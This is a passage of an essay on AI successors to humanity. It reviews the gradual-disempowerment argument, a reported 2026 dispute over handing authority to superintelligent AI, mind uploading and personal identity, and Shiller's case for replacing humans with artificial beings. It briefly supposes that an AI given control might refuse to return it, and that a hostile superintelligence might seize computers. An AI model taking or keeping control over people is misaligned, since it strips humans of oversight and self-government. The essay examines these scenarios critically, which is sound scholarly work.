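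Successors often wouldn't need to restrict anyone. A guardian should first try explaining, and a superintelligence should be able to explain a contract in plain words or build a medicine cabinet that a human can use safely. Successors could also give each human a personal adviser with little effort. Accommodating slower people would therefore burden them far less than it burdens clever humans, who are already held back by warning labels and slow lessons meant for the least able, according to one reader of Hanson's post. If successors redesigned the world and made humans incompetent, they would also have a duty to remedy that before taking away anyone's freedom.

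Guardians also need someone to watch them. A human guardian who empties his ward's bank account may have to answer to a judge at least as capable as he is. No human court could check a superintelligence this way, so humans would need other successors to do it, preferably ones with nothing to gain from agreeing with the guardian. Children under guardianship can also expect to outgrow it, while humans who never changed would remain wards for life.

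### When states and markets no longer need people

People could lose their security and self-government without any guardian or tyrant deciding to take them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "gradual disempowerment" and argue for it in six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because all three depend on human work and thought.
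3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI can pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when tobacco companies used their profits to influence both laws and public opinion.
6. In the end, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may be unable even to feed themselves.

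The argument depends most on the second step. Companies grow and ship coffee for people because people have money, and most people have money because companies need workers. Rulers need people too, since even a dictator has to find soldiers willing to fire on a crowd. States paid for schools because they wanted skilled workers, and Kulveit and colleagues think this schooling helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies two generations later. They compare a state funded by taxes from AI to "rentier states", which are funded by oil and can give their citizens less attention.

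Humans could lose control of the economy even if no machine plots against them. A company whose staff check every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide, and governments face similar pressure from rival armies. In the milder outcome, people get richer but control an ever smaller share of the economy. In the worse one, machines outbid them for land and energy. Entertainment and pleasant drugs might stay cheap even then, so people could have plenty of both but not enough food.

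In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the sharpest criticism of this story, which is that it includes only feedbacks that make things worse. He thinks people who saw their influence slipping would organise, and that the resulting conflicts could slow, redirect or reverse the change. A widespread belief that AI will take control could set off a revolt long before it does, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail by sending customers rushing to withdraw their money. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

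Kulveit and colleagues did ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that companies profiting from AI would spend part of their growing wealth on influencing politics and opinion, and that those who held back would lose to those who didn't. Jedlička makes a smooth, unopposed decline look unlikely, but he doesn't show that people would win the conflict. People would have the best chance early on, because strikes work only while employers still need the workers.

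Norway is a more hopeful case. It has been rich in oil for half a century and is still a democracy, probably in large part because it was one before it found the oil. Strong institutions can evidently survive large revenues that citizens didn't earn. But Norway still needs its nurses, soldiers and taxpayers, so it doesn't show whether those institutions would survive if the state no longer needed people's work or taxes. Another hope is that AI systems that faithfully served their users would warn them and help them to organise. Kulveit and colleagues think such loyalty wouldn't be enough. Each company's AI could faithfully advise it to replace its staff before its competitors did.

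### Handing over on purpose

Some people would deliberately give up control to AI. In the essay *Handing over humanity* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo describes meeting someone at a big AI laboratory who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. It wasn't his preferred outcome, but he saw no other and thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and had already learned that such views were not unusual.

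Teslo objects that people in such a future would be "comfortably maintained" while something else chose their civilisation's direction. She can't see what democracy would mean there, how people would stay useful to one another, or at what point most of humanity would have consented to the arrangement. She reads Scott Alexander as favouring a version in which people first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned, then let it arrange the world as it sees fit. She doubts that anyone could ever establish that an AI was fully aligned.

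Alexander's proposal has some merit, because most people have very little say in where civilisation is going, and a superintelligence under human control would probably answer to a handful of humans. A good AI might treat everyone else better than that handful would. But people who had handed over everything could only ask for it back. The AI might agree if it was still good, but it would refuse if it had changed, which is when people would need some other recourse. Even a unanimous vote for the handover would bind descendants who had no part in it.

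The subject became a public dispute on 25 November, when the news site Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Citing people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, Mills reported that some employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also collected remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in humans. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

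Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman wanted people "to have the agency over the future" and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Neither named Anthropic. Dean Ball told Mills that it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them thought it would be good. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei, the company's CEO, had often advocated human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

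Amodei answered the same day that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was "absurd to suggest" he did. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as Mills reported in a second article, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that criticism. Axios stood by its report, and the Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei hadn't addressed his earlier remarks.

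Both sides say they want humans to stay in charge, but they disagree partly about what that means. Amodei opposes letting AI govern society but often favours letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The passenger in a driverless car can still sell it and, in Chin and colleagues' terms, she sets the goal and hands over only the means of reaching it.

The distinction is harder to apply to larger tasks. An AI that allocates hospital beds or decides who gets a loan is completing a task, but it also has to judge whose needs matter more. A society could hand over many such tasks, each for a good reason, and end up handing over most of its government. It could take them back only if people still knew how to do them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or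 science. A parliament could then have the legal power to dismiss the AI that ran the banks but nobody able to replace it.

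## Do people who merge with machines survive, or are they replaced?

People who became as capable as the machines running their banks could take back control of the banks. Many transhumanists hope to escape obsolescence this way, by merging with machines, and Chalmers also preferred merging to his other three options. But merging helps a person only if she survives it. If the procedure kills her and leaves a brilliant machine with her memories, that machine has replaced her just as much as one built from scratch would have.

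### Three routes and three theories

People could merge with machines by gradually replacing parts of the brain with electronic ones that do the same job, or by copying the brain. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes freezing a brain, recording its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and loading the results into a computer. This destroys the original, though a good enough scanner might one day copy a brain without harming it. People might also link many brains or uploads so closely that they think as one.

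Whether people survive merging with machines depends on what makes someone the same person over time. On a bodily theory, a person is a living human organism and survives as long as that organism does. On a psychological theory, she survives as long as her memories, plans and character continue, each stage causing the next. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, distinguishes a narrow version of the psychological theory, which requires the same brain to sustain her mental life, from a wide version that allows any cause, including a scan.

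Derek Parfit thought that once we know how much of someone's psychology continues, and how, there is no deeper fact about whether the future person is really her. He concluded that what matters is this continuity rather than identity, and that the continuity can be partial.

| | Bodily theory | Psychological theory | Parfit's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual replacement of the brain | She survives if the rest of her body stays alive | She survives | What matters continues |
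| Copying that destroys the brain and body | She dies | She survives on the wide version and dies on the narrow one | About as good as ordinary survival |
| Joining a larger mind | She survives if her body stays alive | Doubtful if the minds fuse completely | What matters continues in part |

The psychological and Parfitian entries assume that electronics can be conscious. The bodily entries don't, so on the bodily theory a woman could count as surviving gradual replacement even if she ended up as a breathing body that felt nothing, an outcome nobody would want.

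Philosophers are divided. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 34% of 931 professional philosophers favoured a psychological theory of personal identity and 17% a biological one. Asked about a teleporter that rebuilds a traveller from new matter, 38% leaned towards survival and 31% towards death. When a 2020 survey asked about uploading, roughly twice as many chose death as survival.

Philosophers have written less about joining a larger mind. Suppose a thousand people merge their minds completely. The new mind remembers each person's wedding, but each person contributes only about a thousandth of its character and plans. They can't all be identical to it, because then they would be identical to one another. On Parfit's view, we can set identity aside and ask how much of each person continues, which may be very little. Kurzweil hopes that human intelligence will eventually saturate the universe.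 Agar replies that such a mind might be a kind of hive in which individuality wears away, according to *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions. A looser link would be much safer. If people could disconnect and still have their own memories and opinions, the link would be more like a telephone network than a single mind.

### A copy made while the original lives

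Chalmers imagines that a scanner copies Dave without hurting him, which leaves two conscious beings. BioDave has Dave's body, while DigiDave runs on a computer and also remembers Dave's childhood. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and keeps his house and friends. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. So it seems that a person dies if uploading destroys their brain.

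One possible answer is that a person survives as whoever continues him most closely. That is BioDave if he lives, and DigiDave if he doesn't. DigiDave's identity then depends on what happens to someone else, who may be in another building.

Another answer is that a person survives only if exactly one later person continues his psychology. Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, objects that even a harmless scan would then be fatal if it were used to make a copy, because two people would continue the original's psychology. Martians could be copying Olson right now, and he would cease to exist without anyone noticing. Defenders could add that the person who keeps the original body is the one who survives, but uploading assumes that people can survive without their bodies.

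Olson also imagines two societies with the same scan of Wittgenstein's brain. The British want only a replica, to spare Wittgenstein himself a traumatic interrogation about his philosophy, while the Austrians want to bring him back. Both would have to do the same thing, so if uploading can move a person into a computer, there is no difference between reviving him and making a replica.

Parfit would accept much of this and deny that it matters. In his Branch-Line Case, a machine on Earth makes a Replica of Parfit on Mars but damages Parfit's heart. Parfit will die within days, and the Replica will live another forty years. He agrees that the Replica is somebody else, but holds that his own prospect is about as good as ordinary survival. In the version Parfit (1987) discussed later, the Replica tells him not to worry, because it will look after his children and finish his book.

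In *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, Weir (2024) uses Parfit's view to argue that transhumanists' desire to upload conflicts with their reason for thinking it will work. They want to upload because they want to live on. On Parfit's view, the usual strong concern for one's own survival makes sense only if identity is a deep further fact, beyond physical and psychological continuity. But transhumanists think uploading will work because they take identity to be nothing more than a pattern.

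Transhumanists could reply that if Parfit is right, nobody has that deep further fact to lose, and uploading is no worse than going to sleep and waking up tomorrow. That seems a fair defence of choosing to upload, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that uploading rescues people from death, because on the same view death is not quite as bad as transhumanists say.

### Replacing the brain slowly

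Chalmers is unsure whether people would survive being copied but fairly confident that they would survive gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain every month with circuits that behave exactly like the tissue they replace. After one month he is surely still Dave, and no later month changes more than the first did. So he should still be Dave after 100 months, when his brain is entirely electronic. Anyone who disagrees seems to need to say which month killed him. If the surgeons replace one neuron at a time, the loss of a single neuron must have killed him, though people lose neurons all the time. A critic could say instead that Dave dies gradually, but then the ordinary turnover of matter in the brain might be slowly killing everyone.

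Weir answers that he could survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not having all of it replaced by Lego. The circuits keep Dave's brain working, but Weir thinks it begs the question to assume that Dave therefore survives. He is right that Chalmers hasn't proved this. Still, a man whose brain was being replaced by Lego would at some point stop thinking, and Dave does not.

Chalmers then imagines speeding up the replacement. If Dave can survive it over 100 months, perhaps he can also survive it over hours, over seconds, or all at once. But replacing everything at once looks very much like making a copy.

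Weber gives a reason to stop before that point. A tree can replace all its cells over the years and remain the same tree, but replacing them all in an instant would create a new tree. Weber argues that an object lasts only if its earlier states cause its later ones, so a new part has to work alongside the old ones for a while before it belongs to the object. In his simple model, an object has 100 parts and a new part takes, say, three days to settle in. If one part is replaced per day, about 97 parts are settled at any time. If ten are replaced per day, about 70 are settled, and if all are replaced at once, none are. Gradual replacement therefore leaves one brain that slowly becomes electronic, while copying creates a second brain.

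Weber admits there must be either a sharp limit somewhere or a range of borderline cases. But his account makes it reasonable to accept slow replacement and refuse to be copied, at least for people who think they survive as long as their brains do.

To keep up with superintelligent machines, Dave would also have to change what his new brain could do. *Weak transhumanism* summarises Agar's worry that a radically enhanced person would find her earlier life boring and irrelevant, which would in effect kill off her past self. Chalmers thinks people can survive even a complete overhaul if each stage is reasonably continuous with the one before. If he is wrong, surviving and catching up may conflict, because the safest enhancements are the ones that change a person least.

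### Agar's wager

In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar (2011) restates a wager from his book *Humanity's End*, doubting that anyone should bet their life on machines being conscious. The philosopher John Searle argued that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them, like a man who answers notes in Chinese by following an English rule book. If Searle is right, an upload experiences nothing, and uploading is suicide. Agar also applies the wager to gradual replacement, at the point where the mind comes to depend mainly on electronics rather than the brain.

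Someone who refuses to upload survives whether or not Searle is right. Agar also expects such a person to have a very good life, because medicine will probably defeat ageing before anyone can upload, and modest implants will sharpen her mind while leaving her brain intact. Uploading might make her millions of times more intelligent, but she doesn't need that to satisfy most of her present desires, and it might remove desires she cares about. Agar thinks most parents would be as horrified to learn they will stop caring about their children as to learn they will be unable to protect them.

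Uploading someone wouldn't settle whether uploads are conscious, because the upload would insist that it was conscious whether or not it was. Agar compares gradual replacement to dementia in a patient whose implants hide every lapse so well that even she doesn't notice her mind declining. Chalmers finds this implausible, since her experience would have to fade while she sincerely maintained that nothing had changed.

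In the book, Agar wrote that any chance above zero of Searle being right was enough. Neil Levy replied in *Searle's Wager* that this rule is unusable because too many actions carry some risk of death. The IEET, a technology-ethics institute, gives the example of crossing the road in its account of the debate. Philosophical Disquisitions reports that Agar then conceded that the size of the risk matters. He still thought people should be modest when well-informed opponents disagree with them. For example, he is fairly sure that everything is physical, but wouldn't bet his life on it for a small prize.

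Let *p* be the chance that uploading is death, *S* the value of staying biological, and *U* the value of life as an upload, with death counting as zero. On average, uploading is the better bet when

(1 − *p*) × *U* > *S*.

Agar suggests that even someone who rejects Searle's view might give it a 20% chance of being right. To justify that risk, an uploaded life need only be worth 1.25 times as much as a biological one. If there is also a 30% chance that a conscious upload would be somebody else, the chance of surviving is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, and the uploaded life has to be worth about 1.8 times as much. Many transhumanists expect far more than that, so the wager depends less on Searle's view than on Agar's claim that uploading would bring little that people want.

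The wager fails if staying biological isn't good. Agar accepts that it fails for someone with terminal cancer, who has very little to lose. It also fails if the risk is tiny, or if people come to want much more than biology can give them. Levy thinks that people who already have long lives and enhanced minds may well want that much more. Agar replies that they would still be choosing before they had an upload's tastes.

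Finally, people could copy themselves without risking death if the original stayed alive. Agar objects that the copies could be dangerous neighbours. Copying would also do little for the original, who would be as obsolete as before and might have to compete with the copy for work.

### Would humanity survive?

If everyone merged with machines, whether humanity survived would also depend on what humans are. Sauchelli points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* that people who warn of threats to "us" rarely explain whom they mean. Many would include a later species that descended from humans and kept much of their culture. Animalists, who think each of us is a biological organism, could perhaps include that species too, but not software.

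Suppose a ruined environment forces people to replace every part of their bodies except their nervous systems. Sauchelli thinks an animalist would have to call this extinction, even if the same people later went back to biological bodies. On a psychological theory, they would have survived. But on some versions of that theory, humanity could also perish if everyone lost their memories, even if every body stayed alive and healthy.

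On some psychological theories, even an AI that engineers built from scratch could be one of us if it had the right kind of consciousness and mental life, though Sauchelli doubts that digital systems can have it. Such an AI might carry on humanity without saving anyone now alive, just as an adopted child can continue a family after every other member has died without saving any of them. Torres's objection would also remain, because it is about the end of *Homo sapiens*.

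### Is merging a free choice?

Suppose that, on an invented scale, a woman values staying biological at 100, a successful upload at 110, and death at 0. If there is a 20% chance that uploading is death, its expected value is 88, so she refuses. Then employers stop hiring unenhanced people, clinics stop treating them, and the value of her biological life falls to 60. Uploading is now the better choice, though the risk hasn't changed. Without using force, other people have given her a good reason to accept a 20% risk of death.

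A choice can be free even when the alternative is bad. A patient can consent to risky surgery even if she will die without it, because the surgeon didn't make her ill. It would be different if the hospital had poisoned her. A company that cut off unenhanced customers to sell implants would be rather like that hospital. Machines that outpaced people would be more like an illness, though whoever built them could have foreseen the result. In either case, a person's consent to merging would mean more if she could refuse and still live decently.

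One argument for a right to remain unenhanced is that competent patients in many countries may already refuse treatment, even when it would save their lives. It would be odd if they had less right to refuse to have their brains altered or replaced. Another argument is that if someone believes uploading would kill her, nobody can prove her wrong.

If Searle is right, uploading kills everyone who tries it, but they all appear to survive. That makes the mistake harder to notice than a dangerous operation, which surgeons can stop performing when they see that it kills one patient in five. Only people who stayed biological would survive the mistake, so even enthusiasts have a reason to want some people to refuse.

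A right against forced surgery wouldn't by itself help the woman whose clinic had closed. She would also need an income, medical care and a vote that didn't depend on upgrading. The transhumanist James Hughes, whom Agar discusses, argues that a democracy should treat all persons equally however much their powers differ. Agar thinks this might work while the difference in powers is moderate and fairly constant. He sees little chance of a stable agreement between people whose powers stay the same and uploads whose powers grow ever faster.

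Transhumanists can accept this woman's right to leave her body alone and still deny that she may stop her neighbour from uploading, since he has the same right to decide what happens to his own body. In *Proteus, meet Leviathan*, Blackford (2005) argues that a society whose members have very different values should tolerate enhancement, and that the law shouldn't treat it as a crime like theft or fraud.

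Delay could also lead to more deaths. In a passage that Weir quotes, Bostrom points out that 150,000 people die every day without access to the technologies he hopes for. That is about 55 million a year. This figure makes the case for uploading look stronger than it is, because better medicine might save many of those people without replacing their brains, and uploading saves nobody if it is death. But a ban would hurt the dying most, and Agar's wager fails for them.

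The two freedoms conflict when the neighbour's upgrade helps to put the woman out of work. Blackford, who doesn't favour prohibition, thinks societies have good reason to limit the gap between enhanced and unenhanced people, because too wide a gap could strain the social contract. That could justify slowing the most extreme enhancements, or taxing those who gain from them to support those who refuse them. It wouldn't justify stopping a dying man from uploading just because his neighbours would rather stay as they are.

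## Would it be good to replace humanity with beings who live better lives?

People who refuse to merge with machines could still make way for them. If artificial beings would live much better lives on the same land and energy, humans might do some good by having fewer children and leaving the world to these beings. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that humanity should do this. Unlike Sutton's argument, Shiller's doesn't depend on succession being inevitable. It starts from a principle that most people already accept when they worry about climate change.

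### Shiller's argument

The argument has five premises:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they choose, including consciousness, emotion and friendship.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings, so these beings could live much better lives than humans do.
3. They could also get more well-being out of the same resources.
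4. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively little cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
5. Humanity could die out without much cost to the people alive at the time.

Shiller concludes that once people can design beings who live better lives than humans, they should bring about human extinction and devote the resources to the new beings. He calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

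He assumes the first two premises but explains why he finds the second plausible. Evolution favoured ancestors who survived and reproduced, whether or not they were happy. Humans have therefore inherited ageing bodies, insatiable desires, and a tendency to be cruel to outsiders. Engineers wouldn't have to give our successors any of these traits.

Shiller calls the fourth premise the Future Beneficence Principle. He derives it from a Future Nonmaleficence Principle, which says that people should not improve their own lives if the harm to future generations would far outweigh the benefit, even if the choice changes who will exist. Large policies change who will exist. If a country keeps burning coal, people take different jobs, meet different partners and conceive children at different times. A century later, a woman in a flooded city can't complain that the coal made her worse off, since without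 it she would never have been born, but most people still think it was wrong to burn it.

Shiller argues that it is hard to accept a duty not to make the future worse while denying a duty to make it better, because the two are hard to distinguish when a choice determines who exists. Suppose coal leads to one population with a well-being of 6, and wind power leads to a different population with a well-being of 9. Neither policy raises or lowers anybody's well-being, so a rule against making the future worse can only be a rule against choosing coal, which is the same as a rule in favour of choosing wind power.

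He adds that most policies have both good and bad effects on the distant future, so if only the bad effects counted, people could hardly do anything. This second argument shows less than he needs, because benefits to future people might excuse some harms without giving anyone a reason to produce benefits. In the same way, the convenience of a new railway can make up for its noise even if no one had a duty to build it.

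Shiller also compares his thesis to Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, which is that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. If an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, it seems to follow that parents should choose the artificial child. Shiller thinks it doesn't matter that the child would be made of silicon. (Whether people may favour their own kind is a separate question.) He doesn't rely on the principle alone, because he thinks much of the reason for replacement is that all the later generations might enjoy a permanent utopia.

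Shiller claims only that replacement is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". He leaves open whether anyone has a strict duty to take part, and he accepts that people may have a right to natural children. He rules out forcing replacement on people who object to it, and he doesn't ask anyone to commit suicide. Humans would die out by having fewer children, or by having artificial ones instead. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half as large as the last, and 8 billion people would dwindle to almost nobody in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. The last humans needn't be lonely, because their artificial descendants could keep them company.

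Within those limits, humanity probably wouldn't die out. A religious group of just 400,000 people that favored large families and doubled in size every 25 years would bring the population back to 8 billion in about 360 years. Shiller's thesis therefore makes more sense as advice to individuals than as a plan for a government to carry out.

### Are there good reasons to keep humans?

Human imperfections might make human lives better, since a life without obstacles could be happy but empty. Shiller agrees that lives need obstacles but thinks evolution is very unlikely to have given humans the ideal number. Nobody teaches children to be bad with money so that they will appreciate being solvent later. If some weaknesses do improve a life, engineers could build beings that have them, such as beings that die, gamble too much or are unlucky in love.

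We could instead use medicine and genetic engineering to perfect existing humans. Shiller expects it to be easier to build good lives from scratch than to fix human bodies, which weren't designed to be fixed. Even perfect humans would need a great deal of food and space. Uploads would need no farmland, so if people can survive uploading, they might escape ageing and need few resources without being replaced.

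Humans might also be worth keeping for the sake of diversity, as gorillas and blue whales are. Shiller answers that engineers could create a much wider variety of minds than exists among humans, and that humans have destroyed a great deal of natural diversity. He also doubts that it is fair to create people with worse lives just to make the world more varied. But he is willing to keep a token number of humans in small communities. This changes his conclusion considerably, because humans wouldn't be extinct. Shiller and his critics would then be arguing about how many humans there should be, and some of them might settle for something like Shulman and Bostrom's 0.01%.

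### Adding up the well-being

Suppose that the same resources could support either 8 billion humans with a well-being of 10 each or 80 billion successors with a well-being of 50 each. A life with a well-being of zero is neither good nor bad for whoever lives it. Suppose also that replacement lowers the well-being of each person now alive by one point, because they have fewer children than they would have liked. The table compares the two options for a single later generation and adds two variations.

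| Later generation | Total well-being | Average well-being | Effect on people now alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion humans at 10 | 80 billion | 10 | None |
| 80 billion successors at 50 | 4,000 billion | 50 | They lose 8 billion |
| 1 billion successors at 50 | 50 billion | 50 | They lose 8 billion |
| 800 billion successors at 2 | 1,600 billion | 2 | They lose 8 billion |

On the total view, 80 billion successors are far better than humanity because they have fifty times as much well-being. They are also better on the average view, which ranks outcomes by their average well-being. Neither view gives any reason to reject Shiller's premises. In variations of the case, 800 billion barely worthwhile lives are better than humanity only on the total view, while 1 billion successors are better only on the average view, because they have less total well-being than the humans would have had.

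A person-affecting view implies that replacement would be bad, because only people who exist or will exist anyway count, and they lose 8 billion points. The successors' happiness is no reason to create them, since they wouldn't be worse off if they never existed. This view is incompatible with the Future Beneficence Principle, and Agar's advice not to create needier beings relies on a similar idea. If replacement didn't make present people worse off, there would be no objection to it on this view, but no reason for it either.

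But accepting this answer also means rejecting the Future Nonmaleficence Principle. The woman in the flooded city wouldn't exist if people had stopped burning coal, so her hardship would be no reason to stop. Shiller considers it extreme to say that people owe so little to the future. On a more moderate view, nobody has to create new people, but anyone who does should create those who will live better. This explains what is wrong with burning coal, but it also favours creating successors over another generation of humans. People who want to protect the climate for future generations therefore can't easily use it against Shiller.

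The total view by itself supports much more drastic action than Shiller does. If only total well-being matters, a thousand years of gentle decline wastes an enormous amount of it, and it would be better to kill everyone painlessly tomorrow. Shiller can avoid this conclusion by saying that living people have a right not to be killed, while people who are never conceived have no rights. He finds it about as plausible that artificial beings should replace all animal life on Earth as that they should replace humans, partly because wild animals suffer so much.

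### What if the successors feel nothing?

Everything in the table depends on the successors being conscious. Shiller argues briefly that they could be. Engineers are getting better at reproducing what neurons do, and neurons seem to control everything a person does. Enough artificial neurons in the right arrangement should therefore behave like a person, and it would then be hard to deny that they had feelings like a person's. He admits that this is open to debate, and that it is very reasonable to doubt whether anyone could ever *know* that an artificial mind was conscious. But he warns opponents of replacement not to rely on that doubt alone, because they would have to accept replacement if science ever resolved it.

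Philosophers are divided on whether future AI systems could be conscious. *AI rights will divide us* cites a survey in which 39% of them thought it possible and 27% thought it implausible. These percentages measure how many philosophers hold each view, not how likely it is that a particular machine would be conscious.

Let *p* be the chance that the 80 billion successors are conscious and have a well-being of 50. If they aren't conscious, their well-being is zero. On average, the total view favours replacement when

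*p* × 4,000 billion > 80 billion,

which means whenever *p* is above 2%. It would recommend replacing humanity even if there were a 97% chance that no successor ever felt anything. The average view has a stranger problem, because a world without any conscious beings has no average well-being at all. If we treat the missing average as zero, that view favours replacement when *p* is above 20%.

Conscious successors could also be miserable. Suppose there is a 60% chance that their well-being is 50, a 30% chance that they feel nothing, and a 10% chance that it is −50. Their expected total well-being is still 2,000 billion, 25 times what humans would have. Some people will see this as a reason to distrust expected totals when a mistake would be permanent.

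Even people who do trust them have a reason to wait. If civilisation could last a billion years, spending a thousand years finding out whether machines are conscious would use only a millionth of that time. Meanwhile, humans could build some successors and live beside them. Shiller's thesis is consistent with waiting, since it applies only once people can design beings whose lives really are much better.

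The assumption that successors would be better off may also be wrong. Shiller is probably right that engineers could leave out human vices, but the case for replacement depends on what people would actually make. A being that never tires of its work is easier to sell than one with a rich life of its own, so developers may favor the first kind.

Successors might not last long either. In the example, each generation of successors has fifty times as much well-being as a generation of humans, so they would produce less in total if they lasted less than a fiftieth as long. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that endangers the species that has it, and that even well-designed machines would inherit this weakness. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without general intelligence, while *Homo sapiens*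 has existed for about 300,000 years and can already destroy itself. The comparison is rather unfair, because it sets one young species against a whole family of crabs that we know about because it survived, when countless other unintelligent animals died out. Klotz is more persuasive when he argues that anyone who creates a new kind of intelligent being is responsible for ensuring that it can flourish.

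### Successors as insurance

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, propose a more modest role for successors. They believe that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that people should try to preserve it. But if climate change or an incurable virus were slowly making human life impossible, they would want artificial successors to be ready, so that some of that value would survive.

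Lavazza and Vilaça take the idea of replacing people with robot copies partly from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother prepares a robot to imitate and replace her dying daughter. Robots could similarly learn a person's memories, habits and tastes. Since nobody could build billions of them, someone would have to decide which people to copy and which traits to leave out. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest leaving these choices to a machine-learning algorithm, because people would disagree and might have no time for a democratic decision. But somebody would still have to tell the algorithm what makes a good successor, which is what people would disagree about.

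The robots probably wouldn't be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça think the robots could still have some value, because they might treat one another well. The robots might also restart life from chemicals, or speed up evolution until there were conscious beings again.

The philosopher Walter Glannon questioned whether creating such beings would produce any value, and whether machines that couldn't go wrong would be superior to fallible humans. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, reply that the successors would be fallible, and agree with him that machine learning can't guarantee good successors. They also doubt that the successors would be categorically different from humans, citing research in which ChatGPT-4 behaved much like ordinary people in tests of trust, fairness and cooperation. But a system trained on human writing could behave like that without feeling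 anything, so the research doesn't help much with Glannon's question about value.

Alexandre Erler, in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), worries that the proposal accepts extinction too quickly, and that the money might do more good if spent on preventing the catastrophe. He adds that the proposal offers little protection against a hostile superintelligence, which could stop the successors from being built or take their computers. Lavazza and Vilaça had suggested that a network of successors might defeat such a superintelligence, but Erler answers that any AI able to do so could presumably have saved the humans too.

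Erler accepts that it would be irresponsible to make no plans for the worst case, but doubts that unconscious successors are worth planning for. Few people would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even if they wrote a great novel in their sleep, and fewer still would if nobody would ever consciously read it. He thinks the case for successors as insurance against the worst case would be much stronger if they were conscious.

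A simple example supports him. Suppose the same money could either reduce the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% or guarantee that successors take over if extinction happens. Reducing the risk saves, on average, 1% of the value of humanity's future. Guaranteeing successors adds, on average, 10% of the value of their world, so it is the better use of the money only if that world would be worth more than a tenth of a human one. Happy, conscious successors might easily meet that threshold, but unconscious ones would probably need a good chance of bringing conscious life back.

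### Going extinct and being extinct

Lavazza and Vilaça treat human extinction as a tragedy, while Shiller thinks it could be a good thing. They disagree partly about which aspect of extinction matters: the process of going extinct, which might take a week of killing or a thousand years of low birth rates, or the state of being extinct that follows.

Some philosophers think that only the process of going extinct can be bad. If everyone freely decided not to have children, and nobody suffered or died early as a result, these philosophers would see nothing to regret. They could accept the gentle extinction that Shiller describes, but they wouldn't see the absence of humans as an improvement.

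Others think human extinction would be a great loss, even if it happened peacefully. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote in the nineteenth century that if everyone refused to have children, it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". On this view, the case for replacement depends on whether successors could make up for the loss. If the loss is future happiness, they could supply it. If it is the chance to complete a scientific theory of the universe, they could probably do that better than humans. But if it matters that humans themselves exist, successors couldn't make up for their extinction.

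A few philosophers think it would be better if there were no humans. David Benatar argues that coming into existence always harms a person, and he recommends that people stop having children. By that reasoning, a gentle decline in the human population would be good, but creating 80 billion conscious successors afterwards would harm every one of them.

The process might also be worse than Shiller expects. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler argues that people would lose interest in much of what they value if they knew that humanity was about to end. A doctor working on a cancer treatment that would take a century to develop would have no future patients to treat, but a mathematician might be content for machines to finish her proofs. How much the last generations lost would depend on how many of them were content to have machines continue their work.

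Some writers, including the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, use "human" to cover any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. If Shiller's artificial beings counted as such descendants, his plan wouldn't cause human extinction in this sense. Someone who promises to prevent "human extinction" may therefore not be promising to keep *Homo sapiens* alive.

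### How other people judge extinction

Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because only the second would end human history.

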